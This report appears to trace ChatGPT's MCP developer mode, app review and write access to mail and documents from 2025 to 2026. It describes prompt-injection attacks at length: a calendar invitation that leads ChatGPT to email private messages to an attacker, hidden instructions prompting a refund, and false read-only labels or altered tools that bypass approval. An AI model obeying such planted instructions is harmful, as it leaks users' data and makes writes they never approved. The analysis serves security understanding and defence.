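Zenity and Radware also had a commercial interest in making the danger sound serious, since both work in AI security and Radware's posts advertise a product for protecting AI agents. But the flaws Radware found were real. OpenAI acknowledged the first, and Bugcrowd reproduced the second before OpenAI fixed it. The evidence for the Drive attack is Zenity's own account, with screenshots of the successful leak. For all three attacks, it is unknown how many people had the right services connected, received a malicious file or email,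 and then made a request that would trigger the attack.

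## Developer mode and OpenAI's warnings, September 2025

On 10 September 2025, OpenAI released developer mode, a setting that lets ChatGPT use every tool on a custom MCP server, including tools that write. Until then ChatGPT had used only the `search` and `fetch` tools on these servers.

OpenAI called the mode a beta feature in its forum announcement, *MCP server tools now in ChatGPT*. It was available to Plus and Pro users on the web, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has launched Developer Mode for ChatGPT*. OpenAI had left Plus, the $20-a-month plan, out of its June and July releases of custom servers, so the first custom servers Plus subscribers could use were ones that could write. By October the mode also covered Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Adds Full MCP Support to ChatGPT Developer Mode* reports.

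### Connecting a server

At launch, a user connected a server as follows:

1. In ChatGPT's settings, open Connectors, then Advanced, and turn on developer mode. (OpenAI has since moved the switch to "Security and login".)
2. Add a connector by entering the server's address and choosing either OAuth or no authentication.
3. On the connector's page, turn off any tools that ChatGPT shouldn't use.
4. In a new conversation, choose developer mode from the menu in the message box and select the connectors to use.

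The MCP server had to be reachable over the internet. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who suggested a tunnel, a service that gives a program on someone's own computer a public address. In OpenAI's forum, a developer whose server required a fixed secret key asked how to enter it, since ChatGPT offered only OAuth or no authentication. Adding OAuth takes work. Removing authentication is easier but would let anyone who found the server's address use its tools.

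In OpenAI's launch video, according to VentureBeat, ChatGPT used a connector for Stripe, a payments company, to check a balance and create an invoice, asking for confirmation before it did so. In a second demonstration, it issued a refund through Stripe and then used a Zapier connector to tell the customer in Slack. VentureBeat and InfoQ mention updating tickets in Jira, a task tracker, as another use.

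Many early users couldn't get this far. One reported in the forum that ChatGPT found the tools on a server but almost always claimed they weren't available. Another had a server with more than 70 tools, which worked much better with about half of them turned off. Several noted that the same servers worked in Anthropic's Claude, which had supported MCP for longer.

### The risks OpenAI named

From the start, OpenAI's guide called developer mode "powerful but dangerous" and said it was for developers who understood how to configure and test connectors safely. VentureBeat quoted the warning the day after the launch. OpenAI has since replaced "connectors" with "apps" and added an "Elevated risk" badge, but kept the word "dangerous". The guide tells users to watch for prompt injection, mistaken writes that could destroy data, and malicious servers that try to steal information.

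Attackers could already use prompt injection against read-only connectors. Developer mode gave them more opportunities, because a user could combine tools from unrelated servers in one conversation. In the Hacker News discussion of OpenAI's guide, one commenter advised people to assume that any tool can call any other tool. For example, a support tool might return a customer's complaint that contains hidden instructions, and ChatGPT might follow them by calling Stripe's refund tool, even though both servers were working as their developers intended.

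Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. The Model Context Protocol blog post on annotations uses his idea to argue that a tool such as `search_emails` is neither safe nor dangerous by itself, since the risk depends on the other tools in the session. The trifecta describes data theft, though, and harmful writes can require fewer conditions. The fraudulent refund, for example, needs only untrusted content and a tool that moves money.

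Mistaken writes can happen without an attacker. One forum user connected ChatGPT to Jira and asked for a summary of an issue. ChatGPT called the correct tool and received the data, but its summary described something completely different. If the user had asked ChatGPT to save the summary to the ticket, it could have replaced accurate text with invented text.

OpenAI's guide recommends precise prompts to reduce such errors. Users can name the tool they want, tell ChatGPT to read a file before changing it, or add a limit such as "Do not push directly to main", which is meant to protect the main version of a code project. These prompts make the right tool call more likely, but they don't reliably prevent a wrong one as turning the tool off does.

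A server built to steal information can collect it through its tools' inputs, as in OpenAI's flight-booking example. One early user reported seeing the message "Safety Scan: Passed" while trying to connect a server for software documentation, so OpenAI was evidently running some kind of automated check. But OpenAI does not vet custom servers, so a pass doesn't mean it has approved the operator. An operator could also change what a tool does after the scan without changing its name or description.

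### Approving a write

In developer mode, users can expand each tool call in the conversation to see its full input and output. By default, ChatGPT also asks for approval before a write. A refund might have this input (the fields and values are illustrative):

```json
{
  "payment_id": "pay_731",
  "amount": 5000,
  "currency": "usd"
}
```

Users can check the input to see what the payment service will receive, which may differ from ChatGPT's description of the action. But they have to open the details and understand them. Many payment systems record amounts in cents, so this refund could be $50 or $5,000, and someone who doesn't know the system can't tell which. Developers who built the server would know, which is one reason for OpenAI to aim the mode at them.

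Users can also have ChatGPT remember their choice to approve or deny a particular tool for the rest of the conversation. ChatGPT asks again in a new conversation, or when the user refreshes the page and continues the old one.

This limits how long an approval lasts, but apparently not which inputs it covers. Suppose a support worker approves a $50 refund and lets ChatGPT remember the choice. Going by OpenAI's description, ChatGPT could then refund $5,000 to a different customer in the same conversation without asking. This is an inference from the guide, which ties the remembered choice to the tool and doesn't mention checking the new input against the one the user approved.

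OpenAI advises users to let ChatGPT remember an approval only if they trust "the underlying application" to make further writes unsupervised. Like its advice to connect only trusted servers, this doesn't prevent prompt injection, because a customer's message may contain instructions that make ChatGPT request another refund. It would be safer to remember approvals only in conversations where ChatGPT reads nothing written by outsiders, but a support worker could rarely follow that rule.

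Developers mostly complained about too many prompts. The first poster in *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, wrote that confirming every tool call made the connectors impractical for continuous work such as database queries. The poster wanted to keep manual confirmation as the default but add an "always allow" option for connectors that developers trusted. Others agreed. The request is reasonable for people who run their own servers, though a developer's own database may still contain text that customers or strangers wrote.

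### Honest, missing and false labels

ChatGPT decides which tools need approval based on whether they write. According to OpenAI's guide, it uses the server's `readOnlyHint` label to identify read-only tools and treats any tool without the label as a write tool. VentureBeat described the same rule at launch.

The table applies this rule to a server that manages invoices. The results are inferences from OpenAI's documentation and not from tests of ChatGPT.

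| What the tool does | Label from the server | How ChatGPT treats it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists invoices | `readOnlyHint: true` | As a read | Lists them without asking |
| Lists invoices | None | As a write | Asks before listing them |
| Deletes an invoice | `readOnlyHint: true` | As a read | Deletes it without asking |

When a tool is correctly labeled read-only, the rule spares the user an unnecessary prompt. The tool's output may still be unsafe, because the invoices could contain hidden instructions.

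The rule is cautious about unlabelled tools. It matches MCP's own defaults, under which a client should assume that an unlabelled tool may write and that its writes may be destructive. But many servers have no labels, according to the MCP blog post, so their users must approve harmless searches as well as real changes. Users who have just approved twenty searches may not look carefully at a request to delete something.

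A false label removes the approval step just where the user needs it. The details of the call would show that ChatGPT had used a tool called `delete_invoice`, but the user would have to open them to see this, and the invoice would already be gone.

The problem came up when MCP's developers designed the labels. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore all labels from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every label a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it, based on what the client knows about the server.

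The Model Context Protocol specification of June 2025, which applied when developer mode launched, already contained the rule against trusting labels from untrusted servers. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for developers, adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on such labels, a rule that covers the decision to skip an approval prompt.

Whether ChatGPT complies therefore depends on what makes a server trusted. OpenAI's guide describes a single rule for all custom servers, including those OpenAI knows nothing about. The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT treats the user's decision to connect a server as evidence that it can be trusted. According to the blog post, most MCP clients do this. That assumption is defensible for a developer who wrote the server, but weak for someone who found its address in an online list.

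OpenAI may have other protections against false labels. Its whitepaper mentions "checks on write-capable actions" and moderation of tool calls, but doesn't explain whether these would catch a deleting tool labelled read-only. ChatGPT has also departed from the guide in a way that was annoying but safe. In the *Feature Request* thread, a Business user reported that ChatGPT had begun to ask before every call and to describe search tools as write tools, even though the server had labelled them read-only.

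A dishonest operator with direct access to the invoices could delete them without ChatGPT or a false read-only label. The label would be more useful for stealing, because ChatGPT would send the tool's inputs, including any private details from the conversation, before the user could review them. Careless labels may be the greater danger to data. If an honest developer marks the wrong tool as read-only, a confused or misled model can use it to delete something without the user's approval.

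GPT actions offered better protection against false labels, because users still had to approve a wrongly labelled action at least once. In developer mode, a tool wrongly labelled read-only can run without even that first approval.

Clients could also use labels to improve their approval prompts. Another MCP annotation, `destructiveHint`, distinguishes tools that delete or overwrite data from tools that only add it. According to the blog post, no MCP client displayed annotations in its approval prompts as of March 2026. Users would have to tell from the tool's name and input whether they were approving a new comment or a deletion.

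The June 2025 edition of the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, to prevent data leaks, and does not exempt read-only tools. A later 2025 edition states that users must explicitly consent before a client invokes any tool. ChatGPT meets this requirement if connecting a server counts as consent, but not if each call needs its own consent, because it lets read-only tools run without confirmation.

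### Whether a warning was enough

OpenAI's guide reached Hacker News on launch day and drew 281 comments. In one of the most discussed, Willison wrote "Wow this is dangerous" and wondered how many people would turn the mode on without understanding the risks. He acknowledged that OpenAI had given plenty of warnings, but thought that people paid little attention to them and that most people experimenting with MCP did not understand prompt injection.

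One commenter replied that the warning was in the guide's opening paragraph and that people who build things should be left to do so. Willison answered that he was happy to let them, but wanted them to do it "with their eyes open". They disagreed about whether a written warning would make developers understand the risks.

Other supporters argued that OpenAI was only catching up with Claude and other products, which already had full MCP support. One commenter had been waiting for that support before using ChatGPT for daily work. Another found little difference from Claude's version except that OpenAI gave far more warnings. Someone else thought the best way to learn the technology's limits was to let people use it, but also accused AI companies of hypocrisy for releasing such tools while calling for regulation.

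These are good reasons to offer the feature to developers, but they don't address Willison's concern about everyone else. As one reply pointed out, ChatGPT has a much broader audience than most developer tools, and any Plus or Pro subscriber could turn the mode on. It was hard to enable by accident because it was deep in the settings. A user also described a checkbox asking people to confirm that they understood, and remarked that most people would think they did.

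Willison was making a prediction and gave no figures on who had turned the mode on or what they understood. When another commenter asked how many real attacks had used prompt injection through MCP, no one in the discussion gave a count. Willison was surprised that no company had yet suffered a well-publicised financial loss from prompt injection, and he expected most companies to ignore the risk until one did.

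His technical argument was stronger. When a commenter pointed out that models are trained to rank some messages above others, Willison replied that even 99% reliability would leave a security hole, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. Programmers would not accept a 1% failure rate in their defences against SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website runs as a database command. If training can't stop every attack, much depends on the user noticing a bad tool call and refusing it.

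The technology press mostly relayed OpenAI's account. VentureBeat, The Decoder and InfoQ all quoted the "dangerous" warning and described how write actions are confirmed, but none reported testing the safeguards. VentureBeat took the confirmations as a sign that OpenAI was prioritising responsible use. It also noted that the launch came on a "chaotic and tragic news day", which may have reduced wider coverage.

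### Miyamura's calendar invitation

Two days after the launch, Eito Miyamura published a demonstration of an attack on ChatGPT's new MCP support. Miyamura is the founder of EdisonWatch, a company that monitors how AI systems use business software.

According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT’s Calendar Integration Can Be Exploited to Steal Emails*, the attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation containing instructions for ChatGPT. The victim doesn't have to accept it. When the victim later asks ChatGPT to check their calendar and help them prepare for the day, ChatGPT reads the invitation, searches their inbox for sensitive information and emails it to the attacker.

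Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails* (2025) reproduces a post in which Miyamura wrote, "All you need? The victim's email address." That may be all the attacker has to find out, but the attack works only if the victim has turned on developer mode, connected both their calendar and their email, and asked a question that makes ChatGPT read the invitation. SecurityWeek adds that the victim also has to approve ChatGPT's actions manually.

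Tom's Hardware links the attack to the Gmail and Google Calendar connectors that OpenAI had released in August, while SecurityWeek links it to developer mode. SecurityWeek's account fits the demonstration better, because the demonstration ended with ChatGPT sending an email and the August connectors could only read. Sending the email required a write tool from somewhere else.

Miyamura told SecurityWeek that "decision fatigue is a real thing" and predicted that ordinary users would trust the AI and keep clicking "approve". A Hacker News commenter discussing OpenAI's guide had made the same prediction, imagining a user who approves a hundred calls and then, out of habit, a command that wipes the computer. Both predictions are plausible, but Miyamura's demonstration showed only that ChatGPT could follow the planned instructions if the user let it. It did not measure how often people would approve.

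A user who looked at the confirmation prompt would have had a good chance of stopping the theft, because they had asked about their day and ChatGPT was trying to email private information to a stranger. However, if the user had already told ChatGPT to remember an approval for the email tool, OpenAI's description suggests that the message would have gone out without a new prompt. In ShadowLeak, the user had no chance to intervene because ChatGPT sent the data without asking.

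EdisonWatch did not report the attack to OpenAI. Miyamura considered it a known type of weakness that wasn't specific to ChatGPT, and the security company SafeBreach had demonstrated a similar calendar attack on Google's Gemini a month earlier. Like Zenity and Radware, EdisonWatch had a product to promote, a free tool meant to block common attacks on AI systems.

Tom's Hardware recommended changing Google Calendar's settings so that invitations from unknown senders don't appear automatically. This would stop strangers from putting instructions in the calendar, but they could still send them by email.

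### The softer wording for organisations

In June 2026, OpenAI described developer mode in its app security whitepaper, which is for organisations that use or might buy ChatGPT Enterprise. The wording closely follows the developer guide, but the whitepaper calls the mode "powerful and intended for developers" without mentioning danger in that sentence.

The whitepaper's next paragraph names the same three risks as the guide and adds a fourth, misleading widgets. Widgets are forms and other interactive displays that a server's developer can place inside the chat. OpenAI tells organisations to treat anything they send to a custom server as shared outside the organisation.

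A calmer description is defensible because, according to the whitepaper, only owners and administrators can add custom servers to a Business or Enterprise workspace, so an employee can't connect an unknown server on impulse. A Plus subscriber has no administrator to prevent this. But administrators can't eliminate prompt injection by choosing servers carefully, and a mistaken write to a company's customer database could do more damage than one to a hobbyist's project. The softer word also appears in a document that companies may read when deciding whether to allow the feature.

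The two documents differ more seriously on approvals. The whitepaper states that writes through custom servers "are designed to always require explicit user confirmation". In the developer guide, writes require confirmation "by default", but a user can have ChatGPT remember an approval and skip later prompts in that conversation. The whitepaper's sentence also doesn't explain how ChatGPT identifies a write. According to the guide, that depends on a label the server supplies. An administrator who relied on the word "always" would expect a confirmation prompt before every change, which the guide does not guarantee.

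## App review and write access for organisations, October to December 2025

In developer mode, each user had to judge a server alone. Between October and December 2025, OpenAI began reviewing apps for a public directory and let administrators test custom MCP servers before approving them for a whole workspace.

### Apps with their own interface

In October 2025 OpenAI introduced apps that show an interface inside the conversation, and the Apps SDK, a toolkit for building them. OpenAI's *Build with the Apps SDK* describes the toolkit as an extension of MCP. Developers use it to define an app's chat logic and interface and to connect the app to their own systems.

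The first partners included Booking.com, Canva, Coursera, Expedia, Figma, Spotify and Zillow. Their apps became available in Enterprise and Edu workspaces on 13 November. For example, a user can give ChatGPT a bulleted outline and have Canva turn it into a presentation without leaving the chat.

According to OpenAI's whitepaper, an app displays its interface in a widget, which runs in a sandbox and by default can contact only the app's declared servers. The widget can also send the model a "whisper", a message that doesn't appear in the conversation, for example to report which filter the user has chosen. Whispers can't carry out actions by themselves, and OpenAI treats them as untrusted, but they give outside developers another way to send the model text that the user doesn't see.

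When someone connects a new app, ChatGPT lists the types of data it may share with the developer and provides the app's privacy policy, according to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). If the app needs an account, the user also approves its OAuth permissions, such as `files:read` and `files:write` in OpenAI's sample for developers.

### The app directory and the new name

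On 17 December 2025 OpenAI opened app submissions to developers in general and launched an app directory inside ChatGPT, which the Plugin Directory has since replaced. OpenAI planned to release the first approved apps gradually in the new year.

OpenAI had reviewed some partners' work by then. On 24 November it released 11 connectors that partners had built with MCP, including ones for Stripe and Monday.com, but these only fetched information. The Atlassian Rovo connector, released on 3 December, could also create issues and trigger workflows in Jira with the user's approval.

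With the directory, OpenAI began calling connectors "apps". The name covered OpenAI's own search-only links to services, partners' products that OpenAI had reviewed, and servers that individual companies had connected by address. The servers were labelled "custom" in users' settings.

According to OpenAI's release notes, apps were off by default in Enterprise and Edu workspaces but on by default in Business workspaces. The smaller organisations that typically buy the Business plan therefore had to turn off any apps they did not want.

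### What OpenAI checks

To submit an app, a developer first verifies their identity or their company's, then enters the server's address and selects "Scan Tools". OpenAI imports the tool definitions, including descriptions, inputs and labels. The developer explains each label, supplies test prompts with the expected responses, and provides a login for a demo account with sample data. TestingCatalog's *Early look at new app submission flow for ChatGPT apps* (2025) reported that the form would ask for positive and negative test cases.

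The submission guidelines in OpenAI's *Apps SDK* documentation, as they stood in April 2026, contain several rules that bear on write access:

- **Labels.** Developers must mark whether each tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, and whether it reaches outside systems or the public.
- **Outgoing data.** A tool that posts a message, sends an email or uploads a file counts as a write tool, so that ChatGPT can ask the user first.
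- **Inputs and results.** A tool may request only what its task needs and may not ask for the whole conversation "just in case". Its results must leave out irrelevant data such as session identifiers.
- **Restricted data.** Apps may not collect payment card data, protected health information, government identifiers or passwords.
- **Money.** Apps may not carry out money transfers or investment trades. OpenAI's later help pages cover share trades, so it has evidently relaxed this rule for some apps.
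- **Unofficial links.** OpenAI does not approve apps that mainly connect ChatGPT to somebody else's service without being official.

The rule on inputs would exclude the flight-booking tool that asks for a traveller's income. Under the rule on outgoing data, sending information out counts as a write even if nothing in the user's account changes. This addresses part of the problem that ShadowLeak exposed, but the rule applies to an app's tools and not to ChatGPT's own web browsing, which ShadowLeak used.

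Each app also needs a published privacy policy that explains what personal data it collects, why, who receives it and what control users have. Reviewers compare the policy with what the tools return. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* lists undisclosed types of user data among the common reasons for rejection, along with logins that don't work, failed test cases and labels that don't match a tool's behaviour. A developer who posted a rejection in the forum thread *Clarification needed on rejection feedback* had mismatched labels and a developer name that differed from the verified one.

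If OpenAI rejects an app, the developer can fix the problem and resubmit, or appeal by replying to the rejection email. OpenAI also reserves the right to remove an app at any time without notice.

The check on labels matters most for write access. In developer mode, a server's own `readOnlyHint` can determine whether ChatGPT asks before a tool runs. In app review, someone other than the developer compares that label with what the tool does. It is unclear how carefully they do this, because OpenAI states only that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", which doesn't guarantee that a person examines every app.

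### What reviewers cannot see

OpenAI keeps a copy of an app's tool definitions but not of its server's code. Reviewers can sign in to the demo account, call the tools and compare the results with the descriptions. These checks can't tell them whether the server stores what it receives, passes it on to another company, or behaves differently for other accounts. The developer creates the demo account, so a dishonest developer knows which account the reviewers will use.

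Review is therefore better at catching careless developers than dishonest ones. It still makes dishonesty riskier, because OpenAI has verified who the developer is and can investigate when users report an app.

In the OpenAI forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a developer pointed out that updating the server before submitting a new version would make the new behaviour live before OpenAI had approved it, but waiting would leave reviewers testing the old behaviour. Someone who appeared to be on OpenAI's staff replied that OpenAI locks the list of tools at submission, while "all actual tool calls still make their way to your live server". They described a common practice of adding new tools and keeping the old ones running for a few versions.

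For a time, the lock had a fault. Another developer in the thread noticed that ChatGPT was picking up new interface files before OpenAI approved the update containing them. The reply confirmed the bug and promised a fix.

At first, developers had to resubmit a published tool for review if they changed its name, inputs or description. One developer waited about two weeks. Another, in *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, was putting off small improvements for fear of waiting another 90 days. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez found that an edit to a single description did not show up in ChatGPT even after reinstalling. Changes to the code behind a tool, by contrast, took effect as soon as the developer deployed them.

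OpenAI has since loosened the rule on definitions. It now periodically fetches each published server's tool list and immediately removes tools that the developer has deleted. New and changed tools reach users once they pass automated checks, without a new submission. The developer of a public app could therefore add a delete tool that no human reviewer had seen. The regular scans let OpenAI notice a changed definition even if the developer never reports it, but they still don't show OpenAI the server's code.

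### Write tools in company workspaces

On 17 October 2025, five weeks after launching developer mode, OpenAI began a beta that let Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces publish custom servers with write tools to their members. This was initially the main way for companies to get write access. OpenAI's *Developer mode, apps and full MCP connectors in ChatGPT [beta]*, in an edition from about December 2025, explains that OpenAI's own connectors were search-only and recommends custom servers for writes. OpenAI had not reviewed these custom servers.

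The process worked as follows:

1. An administrator enters the server's address and chooses how users will sign in. On Enterprise and Edu plans, administrators can let selected members do this too.
2. ChatGPT creates a private draft, which the person tests in a new chat, including its write tools. The writes are real, so a cautious tester would connect the server to a copy of the company's data.
3. An administrator or owner selects "Publish" and reviews the safety warnings.
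4. On Enterprise and Edu plans, the administrator chooses which actions to allow and which groups may use them.
5. Where the server uses OAuth, each employee connects their own account.

According to the whitepaper, only owners and administrators can add a custom server. This is true of publishing, but on Enterprise and Edu plans an authorised member can connect and test a server before it is published. OpenAI's documents are also inconsistent about individual subscribers. The help article, including its current edition, limits Pro users to reading through custom servers, although OpenAI had launched developer mode with write tools for Plus and Pro.

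The controls for individual actions arrived on 6 November, 20 days into the beta. An administrator could then, for example, allow a server's search tool and block the tool that edits records. Business workspaces didn't have these controls, and they had to recreate a published server to update it. Business administrators can now refresh the list of tools.

Other limits in the beta kept a person involved in each write. ChatGPT asked for confirmation before every write, ChatGPT agent couldn't use custom servers, and deep research could use only their read tools. OpenAI removed the beta label from app creation and the app directory on 18 May 2026. Users can now add a custom server without turning on developer mode, but they must acknowledge a risk warning for each one.

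### A delete tool added after approval

Suppose a company connects ChatGPT to its contracts database through a server that a software supplier runs. The server has two tools, `search_contracts` and `add_note`. An administrator on the Enterprise plan tests both, enables them and publishes the app. A month later, the supplier adds a third tool, `delete_contract`.

Nothing changes for the company's employees. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT uses a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and inputs that the administrator approved. The supplier's server now offers three tools, but ChatGPT gives the model only the two that the administrator approved. If an employee asks ChatGPT to delete an expired contract, it has no tool for doing so.

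The administrator may not know about the new tool either, because OpenAI doesn't notify administrators that an app needs review. To get the tool, the administrator needs a working connection to the server and must select "Refresh". ChatGPT then lists `delete_contract` as a new action, switched off, and compares the old and new versions of any existing tools that changed. ChatGPT can use the new tool only after the administrator enables it, and the usual approval settings and the database's own permissions still apply.

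The table shows what would happen after other changes by the supplier. The last three rows are inferences from how the snapshot works.

| What the supplier changes | What happens in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Adds an optional input to `add_note` | Existing calls may keep working |
| Adds a required input to `add_note` | Calls can fail until an administrator refreshes the tools |
| Rewrites the description of `add_note` | The model keeps getting the old description until an administrator approves the new one |
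| Makes `add_note` overwrite the contract, with the same name and description | The new behaviour takes effect at once |
| Puts hidden instructions in search results | The model reads them the next time it searches |
| Starts keeping copies of every search | Nobody using ChatGPT sees a difference |

The snapshot stops an attacker who waits for approval and then adds a dangerous tool or plants instructions in a description. It also stops an honest supplier from giving ChatGPT new powers before the company is ready for them.

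It can't stop a tool's behaviour from changing while its description stays the same, and an approval prompt wouldn't help much. The prompt would show a call to `add_note` with a harmless note, and a careful employee would reasonably approve it. The company needs protection outside ChatGPT, such as a database account that lets the supplier's server add notes but not edit contracts. Backups would also help.

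Refreshing carries a smaller risk. New actions start switched off, but modified ones "keep their prior state", according to OpenAI's release notes. If the supplier gives `add_note` an option to replace existing text, the tool stays enabled after the refresh unless the administrator notices the change and turns it off.

The administrator's approval can be stricter than OpenAI's current treatment of public apps. For a custom server, someone at the company has to approve each new tool. For apps in the directory, OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes an "Enable all new actions" setting. If this is on, a new delete tool that passes OpenAI's automated checks could become available without anyone at the company reviewing it. Administrators can instead allow only new read actions, or no new actions.

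### Who has to vet a custom server

OpenAI's help article tells administrators, "You are responsible for verifying the MCP server and app are safe", and the late 2025 edition contained nearly the same sentence. The whitepaper says that OpenAI "does not vet or certify" custom apps, and that customers must ensure a connected server meets their legal requirements and keeps data in the right region. Even for apps OpenAI has reviewed, the organisation must decide whether they are appropriate for its own use.

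OpenAI has a smaller role. It blocks known malicious domains and screens tool calls. If it suspects that an app is malicious, it can disable the app and notify the affected administrators.

This division is reasonable when a company runs the server itself and can read the code. It is harder to defend when a supplier runs the server, because the administrator, much like OpenAI's reviewers, can test the tools but cannot see what the server does when they run. The administrator may have a contract with the supplier, which helps after something has gone wrong.

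Organisations also had few ways to check what ChatGPT had done. In late 2025, companies could export records of their employees' chats through OpenAI's compliance interface. These records included conversations that used custom servers, but the interface offered no auditing of tool calls. By June 2026, OpenAI had documented separate logs with the input and output of app calls. It keeps these logs for 30 days, so a company that wants a longer record has to download them.

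## Write access to mail, calendars and documents, March to November 2026

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's own apps for Google and Microsoft services could only search them. Users who wanted write access needed a custom MCP server or one of the few partner apps that allowed it. In March 2026, OpenAI began adding write actions to its own apps. By November, ChatGPT could send emails and text messages, edit files, and start a task when an email arrived.

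### From drafting mail to sending it

OpenAI's release notes for the Business plan, *ChatGPT Business* (2026), date the first Google and Microsoft write actions to 13 March, as do its notes for Enterprise and Edu. The actions included drafting Outlook emails, creating Google documents and spreadsheets, and setting up meetings. The article *ChatGPT Gets Write Access to Google and Microsoft Productivity Apps* gives the date as 18 March and says users could also send emails through Outlook, but OpenAI's entries mention only drafts.

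The actions were off by default on all three plans, and a ChatGPT administrator had to enable them for each app. For Microsoft apps, a company might also need approval from an administrator of Entra, Microsoft's system for managing company accounts. OpenAI had updated the Microsoft scopes two days earlier and noted that the new scopes did not turn on any write actions by themselves.

On 25 March OpenAI combined its Google Docs, Sheets and Slides apps into the Google Drive app. The new actions were on by default in Business workspaces and off by default in Enterprise and Edu. From 20 April, Business administrators could limit an app to read actions or choose its actions individually.

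The table lists the main additions, from OpenAI's release notes.

| Date in 2026 | Service | What ChatGPT could newly do | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Google and Microsoft apps | Draft emails, create documents and spreadsheets, set up meetings | Business, Enterprise and Edu, off by default |
| 25 March | Google Drive | Use Docs, Sheets and Slides actions through one app | Personal plans and Business; off by default in Enterprise and Edu |
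| 27 March | Box, Notion, Linear, Dropbox | Write, where the app supported it | Personal plans and Business; off by default in Enterprise and Edu |
| 8 April | Shared Outlook mailboxes and calendars | Send plain-text email; create, change, cancel or delete events | Depends on Microsoft permissions and workspace settings |
| 8 June | Gmail and Outlook | Send a drafted email from the conversation | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise, on the web |
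| 19 June | Slack | Join a channel, create a reminder, upload a file, update the user's profile | Enterprise and Edu, if an administrator enables it |
| 20 August | Apple Messages | Send iMessage, SMS and RCS messages | Desktop app on Macs with Apple's own chips |
| 3 September | OneNote | Create and update notes | Beta |
| 27 October | iCloud Mail and Calendar | Search mail, update calendar events | All plans, on the web, desktop and iOS |

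In the June release, ChatGPT drafts an email, and the user can read the draft before choosing whether to send it. The April update had already let ChatGPT send email from a shared Outlook mailbox, such as a support team's. OpenAI tells users to give ChatGPT the exact address of the shared mailbox.

ChatGPT can send information out by sharing files as well as by email. OpenAI's help page on Google data lists creating, updating, moving, copying, deleting and sharing files among the Drive app's actions. If a misled model shared a contract with an outsider, the outsider could read it without ChatGPT sending a message or changing the document.

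### Why Gmail's permission is wider than most tasks

ChatGPT asks for one Gmail scope, `gmail.modify`, according to OpenAI's list. Google also offers narrower scopes, and many requests would need only one of those:

| Task | A scope that would be enough |
|---|---|
| List who has written, without opening the messages | `gmail.metadata` |
| Summarise last week's mail | `gmail.readonly` |
| Send a message that the user has dictated | `gmail.send` |
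| Save a draft | `gmail.compose` |
| Move a newsletter to the trash | `gmail.modify` |

With `gmail.modify`, ChatGPT has Google's permission for all five.

The `gmail.modify` scope excludes immediate, permanent deletion, so a user can recover messages that ChatGPT moves to the trash. Google has a separate scope for changing Gmail's settings and filters, so a misled model shouldn't be able to use `gmail.modify` to create a filter that forwards all future mail to an attacker. It could still forward messages one at a time if it had a tool for sending.

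Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope possible. xAI follows this advice more closely with the Gmail connector for its chatbot, Grok, which starts with `gmail.readonly`. The connector requests `gmail.modify` when an organisation's administrators enable write tools, and `gmail.send` when they enable sending.

This protects organisations that only want Grok to read their mail. It gives less protection to those that enable write tools but not sending, because Google's `gmail.modify` permission also allows sending. Only xAI's list of tools would then prevent Grok from sending an email.

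Google's choice of scopes is partly responsible. An outside app that only saves drafts still needs permission to send them, because `gmail.compose`, the scope for managing drafts, also permits sending, and Google lists no scope that allows saving drafts but not sending them.

If Google Workspace administrators don't want to approve a scope, OpenAI tells them to disable every ChatGPT action that needs it. OpenAI lists only one scope for Gmail, so approving or refusing it seems to affect every Gmail action. An administrator who wants to block only sending has to use ChatGPT's own action controls.

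The wide grant matters most when OpenAI adds a tool. If a user's connection already had `gmail.modify` in June, ChatGPT could start offering to send mail without taking the user back to Google's permission page. The user would have given permission to send mail months earlier, perhaps while thinking only about search.

### Slack, text messages and several accounts at once

Some of the new Slack actions need extra scopes or approval from a company's Slack administrator. If the administrator refuses, the existing search features still work. Of the actions OpenAI lists, uploading a file is the most likely to cause harm, since it could expose a private document to a whole channel.

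The Apple Messages plugin works through the Messages app on the user's Mac. It can read and search conversations and send messages. By default, ChatGPT asks the user to approve a message's text and recipients. Read access is also risky because many services send login codes by text message. Companies can turn the plugin off through their control for Computer Use, the feature that lets ChatGPT operate desktop programs.

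On 28 August OpenAI let users on Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans connect several Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts accounts. They can ask ChatGPT to compare their work and personal calendars, for example, or search both inboxes. On 17 September OpenAI extended the feature to other plugins and made it available on all plans.

Connecting several accounts to ChatGPT removes the separation between them, which users may have relied on without knowing it. If a personal inbox and a work account are both connected, a malicious email in the inbox might make ChatGPT retrieve a company document, which it couldn't do with access to the inbox alone. Mistakes such as answering a client from a personal address also become easier.

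Enterprise customers can ask OpenAI to prevent employees from connecting work accounts to personal ChatGPT accounts or to other organisations' workspaces. According to the November 2026 version of OpenAI's page on connected apps, the restriction covers only certain apps and doesn't automatically disconnect accounts that employees have already linked.

The iCloud plugins connect with an app-specific password, a separate password that Apple issues for one outside program, rather than the OAuth process that Google's apps use. The user creates this password, enters it when connecting, and can revoke it without changing their main Apple password. OpenAI's reassurance that ChatGPT never receives a password describes OAuth connections, so it can't apply in quite the same way here. OpenAI's announcement mentions finding emails and updating calendar events, but not sending mail from iCloud.

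### ChatGPT Work and the new plugins

OpenAI released ChatGPT Work on 9 July for tasks that take longer than answering an ordinary question. Work can research a subject, use connected apps and files, operate a browser, and produce a finished document or spreadsheet. The user can watch its progress, redirect it and approve important actions.

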